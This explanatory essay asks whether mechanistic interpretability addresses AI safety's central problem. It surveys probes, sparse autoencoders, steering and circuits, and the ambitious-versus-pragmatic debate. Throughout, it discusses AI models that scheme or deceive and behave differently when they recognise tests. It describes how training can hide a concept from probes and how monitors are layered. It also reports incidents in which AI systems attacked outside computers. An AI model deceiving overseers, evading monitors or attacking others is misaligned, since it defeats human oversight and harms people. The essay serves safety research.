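# Does mechanistic interpretability address the central problem of AI safety, or supply partial tools for it?

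## What mechanistic interpretability is and what the central problem is

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). Developers design a training process that adjusts a vast collection of numbers until the network performs well, rather than writing the program line by line. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and that they almost never understand them.

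Safety concerns motivate much of the work. If an AI becomes more capable than the people who oversee it, its good behaviour in tests may stop being good evidence about its goals, so a way to inspect those goals directly would be very useful. Researchers disagree about how much of this the field can achieve. Some aim to understand advanced AI minds well enough to trust them. Others build techniques that help with parts of safety work, and some critics think that even a perfect view of an AI's internals would leave the hardest problem unsolved.

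### One sentence, followed through a model

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. For example, given the text "The kitten curled up on the chair and began to", a good model puts a high probability on "purr".

To get there, the model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. The numbers the model computes for an input are its activations, and they change with every input. The weights, which determine how one layer's numbers turn into the next layer's, stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total (often one that replaces negative totals with zero) and passes on one number. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every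 activation and weight without knowing what the numbers mean.

In getting from "kitten" to "purr", the model presumably represents that the sentence is about a cat, although the word "cat" never appears. A feature is a property that the network represents internally. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron, and early researchers looked for such neurons. A plain-language guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates a different arrangement with an imaginary three-neuron model. A researcher feeds the model many inputs about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). These numbers define a direction in three-dimensional space, and that direction, rather than any single neuron, represents "cat". Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the space has thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

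Suppose the imaginary model represents "chair" by the direction (0.4, 0.7, 0), and the kitten sentence produces the sum of the cat and chair directions, (1.2, 0.7, 0.35). A linear probe is a simple classifier that checks activations for one property. It multiplies each activation by a separate weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. With the cat direction as its weights, the probe gives the kitten sentence 0.8 × 1.2 + 0 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.35, or about 1.08. A sentence about only a chair scores 0.32, so a threshold of 0.6 separates the two. In practice, researchers usually fit the probe's weights to labelled examples. Either way, the probe takes little compute, and someone has to decide beforehand which property it checks for.

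Probes can mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image model that detects dog heads. One layer before the dog-head detector, the model has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer can combine these into an accurate reading of "dog head", even though the model has not yet combined them. A probe on the kitten sentence might likewise combine "small", "furry" and "indoors" into "cat". This would show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

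The search for one neuron per concept ran into difficulty early because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no obvious connection. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the early language model GPT-2, or 1.7 per cent.

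The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, showed this happening in small networks trained on artificial data when features were sparse, meaning that each was present in only a few inputs. Overlapping features can be mistaken for one another, as the three-neuron model shows. If "bread" is given the direction (0, 0.5, 0.6), a bread probe scores 0.61 on a sentence about bread and 0.56 on the kitten sentence, because "cat" and "chair" together look much like "bread". Such confusions do little harm if cats, chairs and bread seldom appear in the same text. Researchers have observed that many neurons look polysemantic, but superposition is a theory about why, and some dispute it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability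 company Goodfire, argues that it was the wrong explanation for the image model that supplied much of the original evidence, though he presents his own account as a working hypothesis.

If features do overlap, researchers need a way to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In its basic form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

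‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here a is the list of activations, dᵢ is the direction of feature i in the dictionary, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The left-hand term measures how far the rewritten version is from the original. The right-hand term is a penalty for using features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The sparsity penalty matters because overlapping features allow more than one rewriting. If we add "rain" to the imaginary model at (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), four features share three neurons. The kitten sentence's activations then equal one part cat plus one part chair, but they also equal, to within rounding, 0.39 parts cat, 0.72 parts chair, 0.19 parts bread and one part rain. The combination with two features has the lower penalty, so training favours it. The SAE learns directions from unlabelled activations, and a person or another model then has to work out what each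 direction stands for. How well real SAEs fit this description has become one of the field's main disputes.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. Subtracting the cat direction from (1.2, 0.7, 0.35) leaves (0.4, 0.7, 0), which is "chair" alone. The later layers then process a sentence about a chair, and "creak" may become more likely than "purr". Such a change is evidence that the model uses the direction, and a probe alone cannot provide that evidence. Astral Codex Ten describes Anthropic using both probing and steering on its model Claude Mythos. The company built a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and then suppressed the concept to see what the model would do without it.

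A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the kitten sentence, for example, neurons in an early layer might respond to "kitten" and activate the cat direction. Attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, would then copy the cat direction to the final word, "to". Later neurons would combine "cat" with the expectation of a verb and raise the probability of "purr". To test such an account, researchers switch off one link, or replace its activations with those from another sentence, and check whether the output changes as predicted. They call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It had learned a method built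 on Fourier transforms, where a person might use simple carries, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

Sharkey and colleagues sort all these methods into two approaches. Reverse engineering, which includes SAEs and circuit analysis, breaks a network into parts, proposes a role for each and tests the proposals. Concept-based interpretability, which includes probing, starts from a concept people already have, such as "cat" or "deception", and looks for what corresponds to it in the network. A researcher can find probes promising but have little hope for reverse engineering.

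### The two halves of the central problem

The central problem in this dispute is how to ensure that an AI more capable than its overseers has the goals its developers intend, and how to check that it does. Checking requires knowing what the AI is thinking and aiming at.

A model's goals are hard to know because most of the evidence comes from black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing while holding other goals. Two models with opposite goals could pass the same tests. Finding "cat" in a model's activations before "purr" appears is a small example of the kind of knowledge that would tell them apart,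 though in a dangerous model an overseer would want to look for a feature more like "nobody will check this".

Whether an AI has the right goals depends on what training produces. Steering changes a model's behavior without solving this problem, because subtracting a direction from the model's activations while it processes a sentence leaves its weights, and whatever goals they encode, unchanged.

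Either task could succeed while the other failed. If a perfect instrument showed that a new model intended to deceive its developers, they would know not to release it, but they still would not know how to train one without that intention. They might try penalising the model in training whenever the instrument detected the bad concept. Astral Codex Ten explains that this can backfire, because if the concept helps the model earn reward elsewhere, training may move it to a different direction that a probe no longer detects. Conversely, if a training method did instil the right goals, developers with no way to inspect the model would have only its good behaviour as evidence, and a deceptive model would behave well too.

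Anthropic divides its staff roughly along this line. Its Interpretability team studies how language models work internally. Its Alignment team develops ways to keep future models helpful and honest, but also works to understand the risks of AI models.

Some people hope that a deep enough understanding would deliver both halves at once. A contributor to the forum discussion *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* mentions "retargeting the search", which means finding the process inside a network that looks for ways to reach a goal and pointing it at a different goal. This would turn knowledge of a network's workings into control over its aims, but it presupposes that the network contains such a process, separate enough to find and redirect.

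### Three questions in one

Whether mechanistic interpretability addresses the central problem of AI safety depends on three questions: whether understanding AI minds is the central problem or only part of it, whether current research aims at that understanding, and whether the research is getting closer to it. People often argue as if these were one question.

Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) treats understanding models as nearly the whole problem. It argues that if researchers "solved" interpretability, developers could turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deceiving, and could watch its internals while it worked. Many of the hardest problems in AI safety would then, it argues, be solved or much nearer to a solution. But it considers the field very far from that point. The essay responds to Cammarata's claims of October 2026, as does *I Can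 See Everything* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. By contrast, Mowshowitz welcomes the claims as real progress, if the work checks out, but denies that they show interpretability is about to be solved, let alone alignment, the task of giving AI the right goals.

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. Nanda has stayed in the field but has redirected his team towards narrower targets.

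Whether current research aims at full understanding varies by group and by year. Anthropic's interpretability team aimed at it for most of its history, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a substantial shift towards safety work with effects now or within 6 to 18 months. Goodfire's researchers are still studying the network's smallest parts, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that people can describe single neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

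"Getting closer" is ambiguous, because researchers could learn more every year about networks in general and still understand a smaller share of what the newest ones do. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and they warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

### From the circuits programme to a list of goals

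People examined the insides of neural networks long before anyone called it mechanistic interpretability. According to a history by Barez and colleagues, researchers in 2014 visualized what an image network had learned and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Over the next two years, others inspected the neurons of text models by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019.

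The modern field dates from 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues began the Circuits programme, largely on an image model called InceptionV1. They treated a network as a composition of understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. In a 2020 text that Olah quotes in a later essay, they described their aim as certainty, because claims about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning. With enough effort, it seemed to them, claims about a whole model's behaviour could be broken down into claims about circuits, which might then serve as an "epistemic foundation" for the field. Olah compares this with computer programs, which reduce to machine instructions even though programmers seldom work at that level. By 2023 he had tied the aim to safety. The "north star" was to establish claims such as "a model will never lie", and he gave the plan a significant chance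 of failing.

Language models made the programme harder because their neurons seemed to match concepts even less well. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) attributed this to superposition, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) placed superposition on the critical path to "ambitious full-model interpretability". If neurons mix unrelated features, researchers cannot split a network into parts that mean something on their own, and reverse engineering stalls at the first step. This is why researchers were excited about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they were applying to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

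*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, has 29 authors from companies, universities and independent research groups. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. These two criteria can require very different amounts of knowledge, since predicting behaviour on any input would take something close to a complete account of the network, while controlling one behaviour more precisely might take only a single direction in its activations.

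The goals that follow are a mixed list, and the review does not rank them:

- monitor AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour
- modify internal mechanisms and edit a model's parameters to suit people's needs
- predict how a model will act in new situations, and when it might learn particular abilities
- improve training and the way finished models run
- extract knowledge that an AI has and people lack, such as whatever a protein-structure model has learned about how proteins fold

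Complete understanding is not on the list. It may be a means to several of the items, but some, such as monitoring, can begin without it. The authors could all sign the list because it did not require them to choose among its items. Within two years, several of them had made a choice. Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai helped write the Google DeepMind team's case for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Jack Lindsey wrote Anthropic's update, and Tom McGrath worked with Cammarata on Goodfire's paper about neurons.

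By November 2026, Barez and colleagues were treating "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability as separate orientations. Ambitious interpretability aims to fully understand how a network computes its outputs. Pragmatic interpretability starts from a safety problem and uses the simplest method that solves it. Its advocates, including Nanda, Engels and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), judge progress by proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for safety goals on future ones. The best-known critics of both orientations are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who hold that the hard part is giving a very capable AI the right goals.

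| Position | Main holders | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Aim at full understanding | Olah, in his writing of 2020 and 2023; Cammarata and others at Goodfire | An account of the network complete enough to support claims about all of its behaviour |
| Build partial tools | Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind; more recently Lindsey and the Anthropic team | Better results on proxy tasks and in safety work on current models |
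| Interpretability misses the central problem | Yudkowsky and Soares | A method that gives a highly capable AI the right goals; detecting the wrong ones is not enough |

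## The case for aiming at full understanding

Some of the safety claims that developers would most like to make, such as Olah's example "a model will never lie", cover every possible input. Olah pointed out that machine learning is badly equipped for such claims because it normally deals in averages. A developer can draw test conversations x from some collection D, set L(x) to 1 if the model lies and 0 if it does not, and estimate the average of L(x) over D. But the model never lies only if L(x) = 0 for every conversation that anyone could have with it, including conversations unlike anything in D.

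If a model tells the truth in 10,000 test conversations, a statistician still cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that it lies in 3 out of every 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that would be 300 lies a day. Even this limit holds only if real conversations resemble the tests, and they would not for a model that lies only when it expects nobody to check.

Olah's idea was to examine a model's features one by one, since it has too many possible inputs to examine. A message of twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. If all of a model's computation used ten million features, researchers could check whether each one plays any part in deception. Olah wrote that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", but he called the idea vague and highly speculative. He also thought that safety might require ruling out only "deliberate"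 failures, though he did not know how to define them formally.

### How small parts were meant to add up

No one would understand the network from reading a list of ten million features. Olah hoped the features would turn out to be organised, and that researchers would see the organisation once they could separate the overlapping ones.

Olah already had examples from image models, where features often come in families. A model may have the same detector at many orientations, sizes or hues, and the weights that connect one family to another follow the same pattern. Someone who understands one member and how the members vary understands the rest. Olah saw a hint of this in language models too, where he and his colleagues had found neurons that seemed to respond to a particular word in a particular language. If a model had such neurons for 2,000 words in 50 languages, one rule with two variables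 would describe 100,000 neurons.

Researchers already simplify the problem by studying features separately. A hundred features that can each be on or off allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, but studying them separately leaves only a hundred items. If there are still too many features to study, grouping them into families might reduce the number again.

Olah also hoped to find larger structures, comparable to an animal's organs. When researchers built image networks with separate branches, similar neurons gathered in the same branch, and a smaller experiment found much the same grouping in networks without branches. The pattern broke down in later layers, and Olah suspected that superposition was the cause. Superposition works best when the overlapping features are unrelated, so it would hide the grouping.

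Studying one model would be worth much more if other models learned the same features. Olah and his colleagues called this universality and imagined a periodic table of visual features. They wrote in 2020 that without universality, researchers might have to study a handful of important models and hope that these "stop changing every year".

Small parts of a network can also explain its large-scale behaviour. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. When a language model acquires them in training, they cause a visible bump in its error curve. Olah speculated that circuits might cause many such changes, and that a map of which circuits depend on which others might explain how models improve as they grow. He compared this with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature but fails when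 the gas condenses into a liquid. A theory of molecules can predict that failure, and an account of a network's parts might likewise help people predict where a rule about the whole network will stop holding.

Superposition is still an obstacle, though Olah hoped it would be overcome. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), early success in mapping features brought tens of millions of dollars into the field, but by 2024–2025 the researchers were confused again. Hyperdimensional quotes Olah as conceding that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If so, nobody will have a complete list of features. The argument that uses such a list to show what a model will never do would then fail, because the missing feature could be the one involved in lying.

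### Gao's argument for understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for the same goal in a way that depends less on completeness. He published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his own view rather than OpenAI's, in December 2025, the same month Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability. Gao asks why anyone should try to understand networks when less ambitious work offers more immediate value.

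Gao's first answer compares two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can add lines that print chosen values, but this reveals only what the programmer thought to check. A debugger pauses the program and lets the programmer inspect any variable. Gao writes that people who start using one suddenly notice wrong assumptions they did not know they were making. He thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when behaviour cannot show which hypothesis is true, as when developers want to know whether a model is scheming, that is, pretending to share their goals while pursuing its own.

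For example, suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is scheming. If schemers pass behavioural tests exactly as often as honest models do, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests the model passes. Now suppose a check of the model's internals flags 90 per cent of schemers and 5 per cent of honest models. A flag raises the chance to 67 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to about 1 per cent.

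This is a strong argument for looking inside models, but a weaker one for understanding them completely. The imaginary check is very useful even though it misses one schemer in ten, and it could be a simple probe. The case for going further is that a probe checks only for a property chosen beforehand, so it will not reveal a mistaken assumption that nobody thought to question.

Gao also argues that the better developers understand why a method gives models the right goals, the more likely the method is to keep working, or at least to "warn you before it fails". He compares a method that works for unknown reasons to fixing broken software by changing settings that sound relevant until it runs again. Such fixes are brittle. He adds that many pragmatic approaches will definitely break at some point, and that people are just hoping they last long enough.

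Suppose honesty training cuts a model's lies in tests from 10 per cent of answers to 1 per cent. The training may have taught the model to report what it believes, or to tell the truth whenever it believes it is in training. The test results would be the same, but in the second case the improvement would vanish once the model could tell that it was in real use. Test scores alone would not reveal this risk, but developers who understood the mechanism would know which change in conditions to worry about, even if large parts of the network remained unexplained.

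Gao also expects this kind of knowledge to outlast current models. He thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most of the mental work people do, will probably look very different from today's systems. This is why he defends research on small models, including his team's work on circuits in networks built to be sparse. He expects that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. They might find patterns that recur across models and use them to speed up that work.

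For this to work, future models must differ enough from current ones to break today's tools, yet resemble them enough for discoveries about today's mechanisms to carry over. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, expects less change than Gao does. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that his 2016 forecast of what transformative AI would look like describes AI in 2026 well. He suspects that AI will change less between now and broadly superhuman AI than it did in the past ten years. If he is right, discoveries about today's mechanisms will carry over more easily, but so will today's probes, and deep understanding will lose some of its advantage.

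A commenter who sided with Gao argued that pragmatic methods that optimise against a warning signal risk teaching the model to hide it, whereas researchers who understood what had gone wrong could correct the underlying cause. The commenter also proposed counting a line of research as promising if it could produce results given ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI systems.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

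Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that the field has ten years. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

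Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to this ignorance. Developers worry that training may produce models that deceive people or seek power, but they have not been able to catch a model "red-handed" thinking such thoughts, so the debate has rested on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. Developers have a similar problem with misuse. They try to stop models from helping people build weapons, but they learn of each jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's restrictions, only after someone finds it. He thinks that seeing inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically.

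Amodei has in mind an instrument like a very precise MRI scanner. Developers would scan a new model for a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. They would then adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses scans to follow a treatment. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, they had found at most 3 per cent.

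In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to ensure that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that between 2030 and 2035 interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. By his estimates, then, powerful AI could arrive several years before interpretability is that reliable. He called for more researchers and for controls on chip exports to China. He thought the controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of that time to get interpretability ready.

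The 2027 target is much weaker than Olah's "never". A tool could detect most problems but miss the worst one, and it could detect a problem without anyone understanding how the network produces it. The target is also hard to check, because researchers can't tell whether a method finds most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are. They can count the flaws they plant in a model, as in an exercise Amodei cites, but flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find.

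Anthropic seems to have said little in public about the target since. Lindsey published the interpretability team's change of priorities on 3 December 2026, four weeks before the target year began. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their reasoning. He also says that real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on outside people and computers, have made it necessary to investigate what a model was thinking when it acted.

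This does not mean that Anthropic has given up on its target. The team has turned away from Olah's plan to decompose the network fully, but a collection of partial detectors could in principle find most model problems without a full decomposition. The change still weakens the case for full understanding, because the company that had invested in that goal for years decided that nearer-term work was more urgent.

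### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asked in a comment under Gao's essay what "ambitious" interpretability is supposed to mean. He wrote that if the aim is debugging, a vision for debugging would look quite different. He then considered three versions of the goal, each weaker than the last.

The most demanding version of full understanding requires one person to understand the AI well enough to answer any question about it without handing the question to another system. Shah thinks this is unattainable because an AI that has learned about the world contains much of the world's detail, and no human mind can hold it all.

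Shah argues that a perfect answer depends on the whole network, because the person has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere would make the answer wrong. This applies even if they have plenty of time and can look up the relevant part of the network for each question, instead of holding everything in mind at once. To say that a model will not lie about its test results, for instance, they must explain the circuit that reports test results and rule out every other circuit that could override it.

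According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (October 2026), Shah's colleague Neel Nanda worries that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even GPT-2's neurons form about 47 billion pairs. Someone could correctly describe what every neuron responds to and still know little about the pairs, let alone larger groups.

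The last version relies on good but inconclusive arguments, in the hope that these are still far more reliable than anything pragmatic methods provide. Shah says he used to be more optimistic about this, but that two findings make it hard in practice. One is self-repair, where other components may take over the work of a component that researchers switch off. The other is negative heads, which are attention heads that push against the answer other components promote.

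Together, negative heads and backup heads can make a simple experiment badly misleading. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score for "purr" and a negative head responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. If a researcher switches off the first head, the negative head no longer subtracts anything, and a backup head that was inactive adds 1.5. The total falls only from 2 to 1.5, so the head that contributed 3 points appears to contribute only 0.5.

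Shah also asks why anyone would still call this goal ambitious, since a search for reliable but imperfect answers sounds like pragmatic interpretability. Still, he likes most of the projects Gao describes and thinks many are more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different future systems. He suspects he and Gao agree on most of what people should do. He mainly dislikes arguing that something would be wonderful to have when it is probably impossible.

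### What survives the objection

Advocates of full understanding can answer part of this objection. Two neurons have a joint effect only if something later in the network combines their signals, and the weights record every such connection. Someone who had traced every connection between Nanda's pointed-object and socks neurons would therefore find any effect they had together. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by Eric Ho, emphasizes that biologists work with imperfect measurements, while interpretability researchers can read every number in a network and run as many experiments as their computers allow.

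But Shah's objection is about the amount of detail, which full access does not reduce. Ho responds with evidence that networks are simpler than they look. Researchers at his company recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of a genomics model. Others found that language models arrange numbers along a helix, which lets them add by rotation. These findings show that some of the detail follows compact rules, but not how much. Ho, whose company sells interpretability work, accepts that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

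Christiano's work at ARC suggests a better answer, although he was not replying to Shah. ARC wants to find explanations by automated search, roughly as training finds the network itself, and then use them to compute predictions. An explanation of a model with trillions of parameters might be far too large for anyone to read, but nobody would need to read it. People would use the prediction, for example that the model's answers will become less accurate in some new situation, and build it into the training objective.

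Christiano uses prime numbers to show the kind of explanation he means. Someone who wants to know how often numbers near a million are prime can test a sample, or can reason from the structure of arithmetic that about one in 14 should be prime. In mathematics and physics, the two approaches nearly always agree in the end. With language models, only sampling works. Christiano can generate maths problems and observe how often GPT-5.6 solves them, but he cannot predict the rate from how the model works.

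Christiano is betting that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. He is also betting that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it through training, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He considers ambitious interpretability quite similar to ARC's programme and says people should analyse it in the same way, though he thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed.

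If this worked, it would answer Shah's point about human memory, but only by giving up human comprehension. Olah was reluctant to do that. He compared AI-automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, which computers have proved in a way that people cannot follow. He also worried about whether developers could trust an AI to audit another AI, though he accepted that automation might be necessary. ARC's version would be easier to trust than an AI's opinion, because people could check its predictions against experiments. But those predictions would still be approximate, so they would not provide the certainty that Shah's second version requires.

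Another commenter under Gao's essay, a mathematician, raised the possibility that researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of a model's inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. For a claim such as "never lies", these separate explanations would be enough if together they covered every input. But nobody can list in advance the inputs that a model will receive, and a dangerous one could fall outside the regions researchers have explained.

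Shah's objection therefore most damages the part of the ambitious goal that seeks certainty about a whole network, but Gao's argument does not depend on that certainty. He admits that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding, and that achieving it "might not even be possible". His claims about debugging and about knowing why a method works also apply to partial understanding, so each gain is worth something even if full understanding is never reached.

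Shah asked how the weaker goal differs from pragmatic interpretability. They differ mainly in when researchers stop. Once a probe reliably catches a bad behaviour, a pragmatic team can move on to another problem. An ambitious team would still want to know why the probe works and what else in the network affects the behaviour. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, judging both kinds of work by results on tasks favours whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it produced any understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a reply to both Gao and Nanda, argues that each side is right about something important but also misses something.

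Even after Shah's objection, Gao has a reason to keep some people working on deep understanding, but no reason to expect that they will finish. Gao presents the work as a big bet with a big payoff, but how much to stake on it depends on the odds, which he does not give. Christiano, by contrast, estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller benefits along the way, would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

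## The case for building partial tools

Neel Nanda used to make much the same bet as Gao. He hoped researchers would completely reverse-engineer AI models, a goal with a "low chance" of being an "incredibly big deal". By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, he saw interpretability as one useful tool among many, with a "high chance of medium big deal".

Pursuing partial tools could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe more, on average, than pursuing full understanding, because partial tools may be more likely to succeed. Suppose full understanding would halve the risk but had only a 4 per cent chance of arriving in time, while a set of partial tools had a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by a tenth. On average, pursuing full understanding would cut the risk by 2 per cent, and pursuing partial tools by 6 per cent. These figures are invented, and someone who gave full understanding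 a 20 per cent chance of arriving in time would favour pursuing it instead.

Nanda told Wiblin that people should not expect interpretability, or any other field of safety, to make them confident that a model is not deceiving them. But he thinks "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI" would be incredibly helpful alongside other safeguards. Wiblin calls this the Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has gaps and developers combine several in the hope that some will catch what others miss.

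Combining safeguards helps more when they fail in different cases. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 10 per cent of sabotage attempts, and a probe misses 30 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, only 3 per cent of attempts get past both. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 10 per cent still get through and the probe adds nothing. Nanda's team therefore lists "decorrelated evidence" among the things interpretability researchers are well placed to supply.

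### Why the DeepMind team changed its goal

Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that they had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering over the previous year. They had begun working directly on problems they thought someone had to solve for AGI to go well, and they wanted more of the field to do the same.

The team saw real progress in interpretability, but thought it had come from highly incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. They think this is because networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb that also matter for performance. In the kitten sentence, the cat direction would belong to the legible part, and the tail might include thousands of small adjustments for the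 sentence's rhythm, its punctuation and the kind of website it seems to come from. The team thinks researchers have made little progress on the tail, and is willing to leave it unexplained or look for ways to limit its effect. As with the features missing from Olah's list, a model's deception could sit in the part that nobody understands, so Nanda wants other safeguards as well.

More capable models had also given the team more to study. Safety researchers had predicted for years that models would recognise tests and behave differently, but before 2025 they had seen little more than a model remarking that a sentence looked planted. Then Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, and partly suppressed the behaviour by subtracting a direction from its activations. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, that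 ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for this. Comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, had worked.

The example is weaker evidence than his remark suggests, because subtracting a direction is worth trying only if models represent concepts as directions, and some of the evidence for that came from attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team accepts that ambitious work has produced useful tools. It has stronger evidence from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving them on measures that turned out to indicate little about what the method was useful for.

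The team wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among many, and its members cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. Their claim is about where the next researcher should go. They argue that curiosity-driven science appeals to researchers so much that the field probably already has more than its share. They disagree among themselves about how much of it to do, and they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Ambitious work would also look more promising if Cammarata's later claim holds up that people can now understand most neurons in very large models. *I Can See Everything* examines that claim.

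### From a safety goal to a two-week deadline

The team starts a project by naming its North Star, the safety goal that matters. Olah had used the phrase for claims such as "a model will never lie". Nanda's narrower example is getting future models to believe they are not being tested. Nobody can study future models yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a model that exists. They ask whether success at the task would convince them that they had got closer to the North Star. If it would not, they look for another task.

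Researchers can also do well on a proxy task without getting any closer to the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such statements and still miss a model that lies strategically. The team therefore tells researchers to look for flaws in their own results and to change the task when it stops tracking the goal. Some tasks can imitate conditions that do not exist yet. To practise for a superhuman AI whose answers people could not judge, researchers might show a current model's answers only to a weaker model and not read them themselves.

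Nanda insists on such checks because interpretability results are easy to misread. He told Wiblin about an experiment by David Bau's group, which edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed thorough, because the model then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. But if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome". Nanda thinks the edit probably left the old fact in place and added a much stronger one that overrode it. The difference would matter a lot to a developer who wanted to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons before releasing it, because users can restore suppressed knowledge more easily than they can teach the model deleted facts again.

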